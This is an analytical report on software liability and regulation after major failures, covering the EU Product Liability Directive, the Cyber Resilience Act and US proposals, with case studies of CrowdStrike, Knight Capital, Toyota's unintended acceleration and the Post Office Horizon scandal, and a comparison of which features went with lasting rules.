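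Under the directive, a hospital patient injured because of the CrowdStrike outage could sue the company directly, and the liability cap in the hospital's contract would not limit the claim. But most of the known losses were business losses and travel costs, which the directive excludes. One passenger in the Texas lawsuit reported anxiety and chest pains, which might qualify with good medical evidence. The others, who claimed for hotel bills and missed vacation days, would lose in Europe because of that exclusion, whereas they lost in Texas for a different reason.

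The directive would therefore have helped patients and bereaved families most, who could already sue under American law. It would barely have changed CrowdStrike's costs.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market from that day. The original text applied to products marketed "after 9 December", which excluded December 9 itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

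Many countries were late in writing the EU Product Liability Directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill on December 4, five days before the deadline.

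These delays matter because a directive is an instruction to governments. People generally cannot sue a company under it until their own country has passed a law, so victims in countries that are late may have to rely on the old rules until then.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive is supposed to prevent most differences. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. The directive does allow countries to keep denying manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland will do so.

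Nobody can say before December 2031 whether the directive has met the five-year test. Its basic effect on software is also uncertain, because courts have not yet decided how safe the public is entitled to expect an app to be.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive applies only after someone has suffered harm. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products before then, as the FDA and the FAA do, but most manufacturers will assess their own products instead of waiting for a regulator's permission. The act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member country. It covers hardware and software, from baby monitors and smartwatches to apps.

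The main duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design products to meet security requirements and may not sell them with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. They must also keep a list of each product's software components and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

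The reporting duties took effect first, on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The schedule for severe security incidents is similar, with a final report due within a month. These reports should supply some of the data that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked after Log4Shell, though only on attacks that manufacturers discover.

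The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. It sets lighter rules for "stewards", organizations such as foundations that provide lasting support for free software that businesses use. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, would probably be one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, announced plans for the Act in September 2021, three months before Log4Shell became public, so the flaw did not inspire it. Log4Shell probably strengthened the case for the Act, which seems well suited to such flaws because it requires component lists and places the burden on companies that sell products containing free code. Legislators added the category of stewards in 2023, after open-source groups objected that the draft treated them too much like manufacturers.

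The two European laws also work together. If a product breaks a mandatory security rule and someone suffers the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, a court can presume the product was defective. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose such rules from late 2027. In the United States, the lack of an agreed standard has been one of the main obstacles to software liability.

### The American proposals since 2020

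Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts. In its March 2020 report, the commission proposed making companies that assemble finished software or hardware liable when attackers exploit known vulnerabilities that the companies have not patched.

The Commission also drafted a bill under which a company would meet its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Otherwise, victims could sue for injury, property damage and financial losses above $75,000, up to 15 percent of the company's annual revenue. Musser notes that anyone harmed during the 90 days would get nothing, however careless the company had been in creating the flaw. But the bill would have gone further than the European directive by letting businesses recover purely financial losses.

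Policymakers adopted about 80 percent of the Commission's 82 recommendations, but not this one, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. In March 2023 the Biden administration took up the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for legislation to make software companies liable. The strategy also promised a safe harbor, or protection from lawsuits, for companies that followed secure practices, and exempted open-source developers from responsibility.

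White House officials then consulted at length, holding a symposium with legal experts in April 2024 and meeting software companies a few weeks later. Nick Leiserson, a White House official, said that the experts favored lawsuits but that the White House was considering a more regulatory approach. Officials expected to finish consulting by the end of March 2025, but President Biden left office that January.

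The Trump administration had shown no particular interest in software liability when Musser surveyed the debate in November 2025. Musser thought only another major attack on the government might change this. The administration also seems unlikely to ask Congress to let customers sue, since it found vendors' attestations too burdensome.

Experts told The Record that the US effort might restart after a major failure of critical infrastructure, or if strict European rules led the industry to seek milder ones at home. Europe now has its rules, but they exclude business losses, so American companies have less reason to seek rules at home.

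### The industry's objections

Software companies argue that liability would make security worse. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, said that companies would spend time worrying about lawsuits instead of doing more valuable work. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, replied that the United States regulates cars and lawsuits haven't put carmakers out of business. The comparison is fair but limited, because a software flaw, unlike a car crash, can harm every customer at once.

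Companies also say that it is unfair to punish them for the acts of criminals, and that deceptive emails do more damage than insecure code. The first objection is reasonable when a foreign intelligence service breaks into a careful company. It is much less convincing when the company has known about the flaw for months, and it does not apply to ordinary bugs that cause harm without any criminal involved.

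Their other main argument is that the market already punishes bad security, because customers can leave or negotiate better contracts. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council answered that some providers of VPNs, which are meant to secure internet connections, disproved this. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed after its outage, which supports Herr. Even Delta, one of the world's largest airlines, had accepted a low liability cap, and a small business could hardly expect better terms.

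### How careful is careful enough?

All software contains bugs, so a liability law needs a way to separate bad luck from carelessness. The Solarium Commission's 90-day deadline is easy to apply but covers only flaws that a company knows about. Jim Dempsey of Stanford argues that companies should also be liable for flaws that proper coding would have prevented.

Dempsey proposes strict liability for a list of inexcusable practices, such as a password that customers cannot change, and a safe harbor for companies that use secure methods. Courts would judge everything in between by the rules for defective products. Critics of such lists reply that even a bad practice may be harmless in a program that nobody has reason to attack. The law professor Bryan Choi argues that software is too complex for any fixed standard, so courts should compare developers with their peers.

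Product liability has a different problem. For most software flaws, a reasonable alternative design obviously existed, because the fix is a few lines of code. Musser argues that the hard question is how much effort the developer should have spent looking for the flaw. Answering it requires evidence about testing and review, so a product liability case would closely resemble a negligence case.

A safe harbor would make the outcome of lawsuits more predictable, but the law will change little if every company can qualify by filling in a form. If few companies can qualify, most will still face the unpredictable lawsuits that the safe harbor was supposed to prevent.

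### NotPetya and the limits of liability for vulnerabilities

American proposals mostly cover vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, not ordinary bugs. Their supporters want to limit the number of lawsuits and protect the country from foreign hackers. Musser's main objection to this approach is based on two incidents that did similar damage.

In 2017, Russian state hackers hid malicious code in accounting software from Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company. The malware, NotPetya, spread around the world and disabled computers in many businesses. Musser puts the losses at about $10 billion and gives a similar figure for the CrowdStrike outage. Under most proposals, Linkos could be liable because attackers were involved, but CrowdStrike could not. Musser considers this backward because CrowdStrike took a risk by cutting corners, while Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such capable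 attackers.

This contrast is slightly overstated. Ukraine's cyberpolice said in 2017 that Linkos had ignored repeated warnings about its security, so it may have been less helpless than Musser suggests. The Solarium Commission's bill would also have protected Linkos unless it had left a known vulnerability unpatched for 90 days. Even so, it would be strange for a law to excuse a company like CrowdStrike, which crashed its customers' computers itself, and punish one that merely failed to stop a criminal from doing so.

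The distinction could also encourage bad decisions. Suppose a company has 89 days' notice of a vulnerability that attackers are unlikely to use, and its only patch is unreliable. The company risks a lawsuit if it waits, but the law does not apply if it releases the patch and breaks its customers' computers. This dilemma is realistic because patches can cause problems. Intel once corrected a vulnerability in its processors with a patch that, according to a lawsuit, slowed them by up to 50 percent. The customers' negligence claims failed because of the economic loss rule.

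### The risk of bankruptcy

The most serious objection to broad liability is that one mistake could destroy a useful company. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, gives three reasons. Every customer has the same code, so a flaw can harm all of them at once. Financial losses then spread to people who never used the software, such as airline passengers. And many software markets have a few dominant companies, so the bankruptcy of one would leave customers with fewer alternatives. Four companies hold more than half of the market for the type of security software CrowdStrike sells, and CrowdStrike alone has about 20 percent.

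A tenant fell on a dark staircase during a blackout in New York City and sued the electricity company, Con Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that the company owed a duty only to customers it had a contract with. The landlord paid for the stairwell's electricity, so the tenant's claim failed despite the physical injury.

A cap on damages is difficult to design. The Solarium Commission's draft set a limit of 15 percent of a vendor's annual revenue but did not make clear whether it applied to each lawsuit or to all of them together. If 425 large companies could each recover 15 percent, the vendor would owe almost 64 times its annual revenue. If the limit covered all the lawsuits together, the first few victims to win in court could take the full amount and leave nothing for the rest.

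A shared limit of 15 percent of annual revenue would have covered only a small part of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's revenue in the financial year of the outage was just under $4 billion, so the limit would have been about $600 million. Parametrix estimated the losses of the Fortune 500 alone at $5.4 billion. If those companies had divided the money in proportion to their losses, each would have received about 11 cents on the dollar, with nothing left for anyone else. Delta, which says it lost $500 million, would have received about $55 million, still several times what CrowdStrike says its contract allows.

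Musser suggests that a vendor facing too many claims could ask a court to combine them in a single class action that no victim may leave. The court would then divide a limited fund among all the victims. Victims would no longer race to sue first, and the vendor would stay in business, but most victims would still bear most of their losses.

Congress could also start with software that can injure people, such as medical device software, where a flaw is less likely to harm millions at once. Another model is the nuclear industry, in which operators buy as much insurance as they can and the government covers losses above that. Musser doubts this would work for software, because the companies are too varied to share the costs fairly and a government guarantee would be enormously expensive.

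### Software development as a profession

Musser would prefer to treat software developers somewhat like lawyers or accountants, whose clients can already sue over purely financial losses. A client cannot easily judge a lawyer's work, and a lawyer can promise to be careful but not to win. Similarly, software customers usually cannot see the code, and no developer can honestly promise that it has no bugs.

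Under this approach, a developer would owe a duty of care to its customers and to very few others. The duty would cover bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and the developer could not disclaim it by contract. Delta could then recover more than the cap by proving ordinary rather than gross negligence. Linkos's customers could also sue, but they would lose if the company had been as careful as its peers. Volunteers who give their code away would not be liable because they have no customers. Musser sees this as an advantage over liability for vulnerabilities, which occur in free software too. None of the writings DFRLab reviewed supported making open-source developers liable.

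Musser's proposal would let business customers recover financial losses but leave out strangers, almost the reverse of the European directive, which lets injured strangers sue but gives businesses nothing. The passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage would get nothing under either. Shoppers whose data a hacker stole from a store's software supplier would also get nothing, unless some other law protected them. Musser answers that the store would still have a strong reason to sue, since its own costs would far exceed those of any one shopper.

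Applying malpractice law to software raises practical difficulties. Software developers do not need a license, and American courts have been reluctant to call their work a profession. Malpractice law usually holds individuals responsible, but most developers work for large companies and could not pay for the losses from an outage. Musser also admits that a vendor with millions of customers could still go bankrupt, so the law might need a cap on damages or a limited fund anyway. Unless courts stop enforcing the liability caps in software contracts, Congress would have to override them, and these are the terms software companies most want to keep.

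## Three more failures: Knight Capital, Toyota and the Post Office

Software failures may be more likely to lead to lasting rules when people die. This fits the 737 MAX crashes, which led to a detailed law, and the CrowdStrike outage, which has led to none. It fits the Morris worm badly, since that attack hurt nobody but led to the creation of CERT. Five cases are also too few to settle the question, and choosing famous ones may bias the comparison, because a failure sometimes becomes famous partly because a law followed it.

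Three more failures, also well known, allow a further test. In 2012 a faulty software installation cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. From 2009 Toyota faced claims that its cars had accelerated by themselves and killed people. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of innocent people of theft and fraud, partly because of data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

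### Knight Capital's faulty installation

Knight Capital executed stock orders for other brokers. Its automated router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight no longer used. When it was in use, the function had counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to an earlier point in the program. This left the old function unable to stop when an order was filled, but nobody noticed because the function was not in use.

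In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician did not update one. A marker in each order switched on the new code, but Knight had once used the same marker to switch on the old function, and it still did so on the eighth server.

When the market opened on August 1, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the SEC (2013). Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. Its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed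 these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's leftover code harmed mainly Knight itself, unlike the leftover code that overheated the catheter in Paramjit Singh's heart. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days and that a group of firms, including its rival Getco, rescued it. Knight and Getco merged the year after the rescue. Because Knight bore most of the loss, the failure never tested the economic loss rule.

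In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay the SEC $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. The SEC had charged Knight under the market access rule, which requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive financial risk. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Knight's trading failure led to the first case under the rule, which the SEC had already adopted in 2010.

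### Where Regulation SCI came from

The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in November 2014. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger private trading venues and the organizations that process market data, a group the SEC estimated at 44 when it proposed the rule. They must have policies to keep their systems reliable and secure, and they must correct serious problems and report them to the SEC and affected members. They must also review their systems every year and test their backups with their members.

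The SEC proposed the rule in March 2013, seven months after Knight's failure, and lawyers who summarized it named different events as its trigger. Bracewell's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* names the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. A law firm's memo republished by Mondaq names Knight's failure and the technical problems that disrupted the 2012 stock market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS.

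The SEC's own explanation, in *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), is broader. It cites "a confluence of factors", including the markets' growing dependence on complex technology and a series of recent failures. The recent failures it describes in most detail occurred at exchanges and other trading venues after the rule was proposed. In April 2013, for example, a software bug delayed the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange by more than three hours. That August, a data system failure halted trading in every Nasdaq-listed stock for about as long.

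In this account, the SEC mentions Knight only in a footnote. It says there that Knight claimed to have lost at least $30 million when Nasdaq mishandled Facebook's debut, and that a commenter had included Knight in a list of costly system problems.

Much of the rule's content was older than any of these events. The SEC had inspected exchanges' technology since around 1990 under a voluntary program. In 2004 GAO recommended making compliance mandatory, because it believed that some participants had not properly acted on the inspectors' recommendations. The SEC did not act on this for almost nine years. The run of failures from 2010 to 2013 probably explains why it finally did, and Knight's was one of the largest. Two months after Knight's failure, the SEC held a public discussion of trading technology, where Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, said that nobody can build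 "unfailable software".

The rule the SEC adopted did not cover ordinary brokers, even those with large automated systems (Regulation Tomorrow, 2014). The only brokers the 2013 draft would have covered were those that ran large private trading venues, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. This was perhaps the most controversial part of the rule. Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Regulation to Govern the Technology Systems* reports that the SEC acknowledged some of the firms it had left out could endanger the market.

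The commissioners approved the rule unanimously but disagreed about this gap. Two of them, Luis Aguilar and Kara Stein, wanted more work on brokers that trade by algorithm, while Daniel Gallagher and Michael Piwowar were satisfied that the rule avoided unnecessary costs (SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*). The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told the staff to recommend whether similar rules should apply to brokers, according to Gibson Dunn (2014). In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule, which people often attribute to Knight's failure, therefore still doesn't cover firms like Knight.

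Regulation SCI is a lasting change that has been in force since February 2015. In 2024 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to pay $10 million because its subsidiaries had not promptly reported an intrusion. Knight's failure probably helped bring the rule about, but the exchanges' own failures and the weakness of the voluntary program mattered more. Nobody died in any of these incidents, so a lasting rule does not require deaths. The SEC already supervised the exchanges and could adopt the rule without a new law from Congress.

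### Toyota and unintended acceleration

On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty highway patrol officer, was driving three relatives near San Diego in a Toyota-made Lexus when it accelerated out of control. All four died. Investigators concluded that a floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of their floor mats and, in January 2010, another 2.3 million because their pedals could stick.

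Many drivers suspected the software. In these cars, sensors measured the accelerator pedal's position, and a computer, rather than a cable, controlled how far the throttle opened and so how much power the engine produced. By May 2010, people had filed complaints with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, alleging that 89 deaths were linked to unintended acceleration in Toyotas. In most cases, nobody had established the cause.

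NHTSA asked NASA for help because it had too few software experts. NASA's engineers spent ten months on the question and examined about 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous incidents. They warned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. NHTSA also looked at data recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers blamed the car for a crash. In more than half, the recorder showed no braking just before the impact, which suggests that many of these drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

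An Oklahoma jury heard a different account in October 2013. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry in September 2007 when the car sped up and crashed into an embankment. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout's lawyers presented the car's skid mark, about 150 feet long, as evidence that she had braked.

Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer whose team had spent many months studying Toyota's code in a guarded room. Barr testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the program's tasks while the throttle was open. The same task ran several of the safety checks, so if it stopped, the protection against that failure could stop too. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified that Toyota's design and coding practices fell short of what a safety-critical system needs.

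Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Barr's team had deliberately stopped the task in a test car, but nobody had shown that it had stopped by itself in Bookout's. The lawyers could also point to NASA's result. Barr answered that NASA had less time and wrongly believed the computer's memory could correct its own errors.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. NASA looked for a fault that would explain a large number of complaints and did not find one. Barr showed that the software could fail dangerously, but not that it had. Such a failure might leave no trace, so the jury had to decide what was more likely. The parents of India Graves had lost their case over a silent monitor because the judges excluded their software experts. Bookout's experts presented a detailed study of the code to the jury, which may explain why she won.

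The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages, but Toyota settled before the jury could consider them. No appeals court reviewed the verdict, so it set no precedent, but it soon led Toyota to begin settling hundreds of other injury and death claims. Toyota had already agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners who said their cars had lost value. Their losses were only financial, but they relied largely on warranty and consumer protection claims, which the economic loss rule does not generally block.

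### What Toyota's $1.2 billion penalty was for

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, at the time the largest penalty of its kind for a carmaker in the United States. The Justice Department had charged it with wire fraud for misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. Toyota had assured customers in 2009 that its recall dealt with the root cause, even though it knew that the mats could trap pedals in other models and that some pedals could stick. The charge did not allege any fault in the code, although reports of the settlement sometimes give the impression that Toyota paid for defective software.

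Toyota's agreement deferred the prosecution for three years, as Boeing's first agreement over the 737 MAX did. Toyota had to accept an independent monitor, and a judge dismissed the charge in 2017. In both cases, prosecutors used ordinary fraud law to punish what the company had said about a danger, so neither case settled how carefully a company must design its software.

In April 2012, NHTSA proposed a rule that would have required a brake override in new cars with electronic throttles. An override cuts the engine's power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. It would probably have helped Saylor, but it is itself software, so it might not help if the computer running it has failed. The agency appears never to have finalized the rule. Toyota and most other carmakers installed overrides anyway, which removed much of the pressure for a rule but left them free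 to change or drop the feature.

Congress also responded in 2012, when it used a large transport law to tell NHTSA to set up an internal council on vehicle electronics and software and to examine whether such systems needed safety standards. NHTSA reported back in 2016 without proposing a general standard. Carmakers have an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, ISO 26262, but the United States does not require them to follow it, and work on it began years before the Saylor crash.

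The proposed override rule clearly followed the failure, and its content fits the trapped pedals so closely that the failure very probably inspired it. But it never became binding, so it does not count as lasting regulation. The 2012 law left only a council that cannot give carmakers orders. Toyota is therefore strong evidence that deaths are not enough to produce a binding rule, since none followed a well-publicized fatal crash, dozens of alleged deaths and intense attention from Congress. However, the undisputed deaths involved mats and pedals, so officials had less reason to regulate code.

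NHTSA also had weaker powers than the FAA. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need the agency's approval before selling a new model. The FAA could refuse to certify a MAX until Boeing changed its software, whereas NHTSA would have had to write a standard first or prove a defect afterwards.

### Horizon and the convicted subpostmasters

Britain's Post Office belongs to the government, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of the Japanese firm Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster cover it.

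Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for instance, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the accounts were out by £24,000.

The Post Office could prosecute people without going through the police or public prosecutors. Between 1999 and 2015 courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on evidence from Horizon, compared with about 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases. In 2010 a judge sent Seema Misra to prison while she was pregnant for stealing £74,000, although no theft had taken place.

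A rule of evidence made these convictions easier. Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical as computers became more common, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then relied on a presumption that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it does not.

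The Post Office had supported this change when the Law Commission consulted on it, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. It then prosecuted subpostmasters without having to prove that Horizon was reliable. A subpostmaster who blamed the computer needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. Here the change in the law came before most of the harm and contributed to it.

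### The 2024 Act and the compensation schemes

In 2019 a group of 555 subpostmasters won a lawsuit in which the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, including Misra's. But most of the other convicted subpostmasters still had to appeal one at a time, and many did not want to return to court.

This changed in January 2024, when the television channel ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal. The drama reached millions of people who had not followed the story, though Computer Weekly points out that it revealed nothing new. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on May 24 that year. The Act quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without asking judges to review each case. Scotland passed a similar law.

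The Act does not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters. Flinders (2026) reports in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* that these cases were still under review in July 2026. The Act also leaves out convictions based on Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. The Post Office angered campaigners by opposing the first Capture appeal, Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the result.

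The victims' compensation depends on how the Post Office treated them.

| Scheme | Who can claim | Fixed payment available instead of a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Subpostmasters who lost money but had no conviction and did not join the group lawsuit | £75,000 |
| Group Litigation Order Scheme | Members of the group lawsuit without a conviction | £75,000 |
| Overturned convictions scheme | People whose convictions a court quashed | £600,000 |
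| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions the 2024 Act quashed | £600,000 |

The members of the group lawsuit needed their own compensation scheme because lawyers and litigation funders had taken most of their £57.75 million settlement. By mid-2025 the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

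Taxpayers have funded these payments. Fujitsu told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but neither the Act nor the schemes imposed a legal duty on companies whose software produces false evidence.

A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covered the harm to the victims and their compensation, leaving the question of responsibility to a later volume. The inquiry found that 13 people, six of them former subpostmasters, may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Hyde gives a figure of at least seven.

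### Does the law still presume that computers work?

In January 2025 the British Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Nearly every prosecution now includes something from a computer, and trials could become much slower if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone and breath-testing device. The ministry therefore concentrated on software that generates evidence and set aside simpler material such as text messages and photographs.

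More than a year later, opponents of the presumption tried to end it by amending a bill on victims and courts. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed that a court could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the response of Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, to concerns that this would cause delays. He said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany expects systems to pass formal tests, yet criminal trials in those countries have not stopped.

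The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026. Arbuthnot accepted this but complained that it left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Another member of the Lords asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, according to Westminster Brief. Requiring prosecutors to hand over error logs early could help with this, even if the presumption survived.

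The bill became law in May, according to UK Parliament (2026). The committee that writes the rules did not list computer evidence on its agenda ten days after the debate or in June (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*). At the June meeting, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the committee may have little power to remove it.

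The changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules that took effect in October 2026 deal largely with other matters, such as support for witnesses and sentencing hearings (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*). Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". By late 2026, however, the presumption appears not to have changed.

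Horizon clearly caused the 2024 Act, whose title includes the system's name. The Act is too recent for the five-year test, and it corrects past convictions without changing how courts will treat the next faulty program. The Post Office has stopped bringing its own prosecutions, but that is only a change of practice. Horizon therefore also counts against the simple explanation. People died and people went to prison, and almost everyone in the Lords debate agreed that the presumption had contributed to the injustice. Yet more than two years after quashing the convictions, Parliament had still not replaced the presumption.

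## Which features went with lasting rules

The number of victims may matter less than other features of a failure, such as whether a regulator already oversaw the product or whether an attacker was involved. Toyota's crashes and the Horizon prosecutions ruined lives, but neither has led to a binding rule on software. The Morris worm hurt nobody, yet it led to a response team that still operates.

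| | Therac-25 | Morris worm | 737 MAX | Log4Shell | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital | Toyota | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | Yes | No | Yes | None known | Minor, alleged | No | Yes | Suicides, prison |
| Purely financial loss | No | Yes | Airlines only | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Some car owners | Partly |
| Licensing regulator | FDA | None | FAA | None | None | SEC supervised firms, not code | NHTSA set standards only | None |
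| One identifiable maker | Yes | No | Yes | Volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside attacker | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Repetition | Six overdoses | No | Two crashes | Many attacks | No | Other market failures | Many complaints | Hundreds of convictions |
| Official investigation | None | GAO | Several | Review board | Hearing only | SEC | NHTSA, NASA | Public inquiry |
| Organized victims | Hospitals | Affected sites | Families | No | Lawsuits only | No | Lawsuits only | Yes |
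| Reforms already drafted | Unclear | Crime law in force | Some | Most | In Europe | Recommended in 2004 | None known | None known |
| Result: liability | None | Intruders only | None | None | None so far | None | None | None for the maker |
| Result: regulation | 1990 Act, weak link | None | 2020 Act | Attestation, optional since 2026 | None | Regulation SCI, partial link | Proposal only | Convictions quashed, evidence rule unchanged |
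| Result: institutions | None | CERT, FIRST | None | Review board, inactive since 2025 | None | None | Internal council | Compensation schemes |

None of the eight failures made software makers more liable to the people they harm. AECL, Boeing and Toyota paid victims under existing law. The only lasting change in liability was the ruling that Morris was guilty even though he had not intended the damage, and it applies only to intruders. Europe later made software makers more liable, but no single failure prompted the change. Because the result for makers was the same in all eight cases, no difference between the failures can explain it. The comparison is therefore useful mainly for regulation and institutions.

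### Deaths and injuries

Deaths were neither necessary for a lasting change nor enough to produce one. The Therac-25, the 737 MAX and Toyota's cars killed people, and the Horizon scandal may have driven 13 people to suicide. Of these four failures, only the MAX crashes clearly caused a lasting rule. Congress would very probably have passed the 1990 device law without the Therac-25 accidents. The four failures without known deaths led to lasting changes about as often. The Morris worm led to CERT, and Knight's loss helped bring about Regulation SCI.

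One reason may be that people injured by a product can already sue. The families of the 737 MAX victims could sue Boeing without a new law from Congress, so the crashes did not reveal an obvious gap in liability law. Businesses that lose money because of bad software do face such a gap, but they attract much less sympathy.

Deaths may matter more over a longer period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, gives examples from other industries. The US began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation standards became much stricter after accidents such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. Earlier disasters thus helped build the agencies that later dealt with the Therac-25 and the MAX.

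Even these examples had other causes. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, lists congressional hearings on food and drug bills from December 1933, almost four years before the poisonings. Aviation companies pushed for the first federal air safety law in 1926 because they believed their business could not reach its full potential without one.

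### An existing regulator

The outcomes match better with whether a regulator was already in place. Lasting regulation followed the Therac-25, 737 MAX and Knight trading failures, all in industries where a federal agency already had strong powers. It did not follow any of the other five failures.

An existing agency has staff who can write and enforce a rule, and it may not need a new law to do so. The SEC, for example, adopted Regulation SCI by a vote of its commissioners. A licensing regulator can also withhold approval that a company needs, as the FAA did when it refused to certify the MAX-7 until Boeing had changed the software. And when the government has approved a dangerous product, as it had with the MAX but not with Log4j or CrowdStrike's update, Congress can start by correcting the government's own mistakes. Much of the 2020 Act restricts how the FAA may delegate its work.

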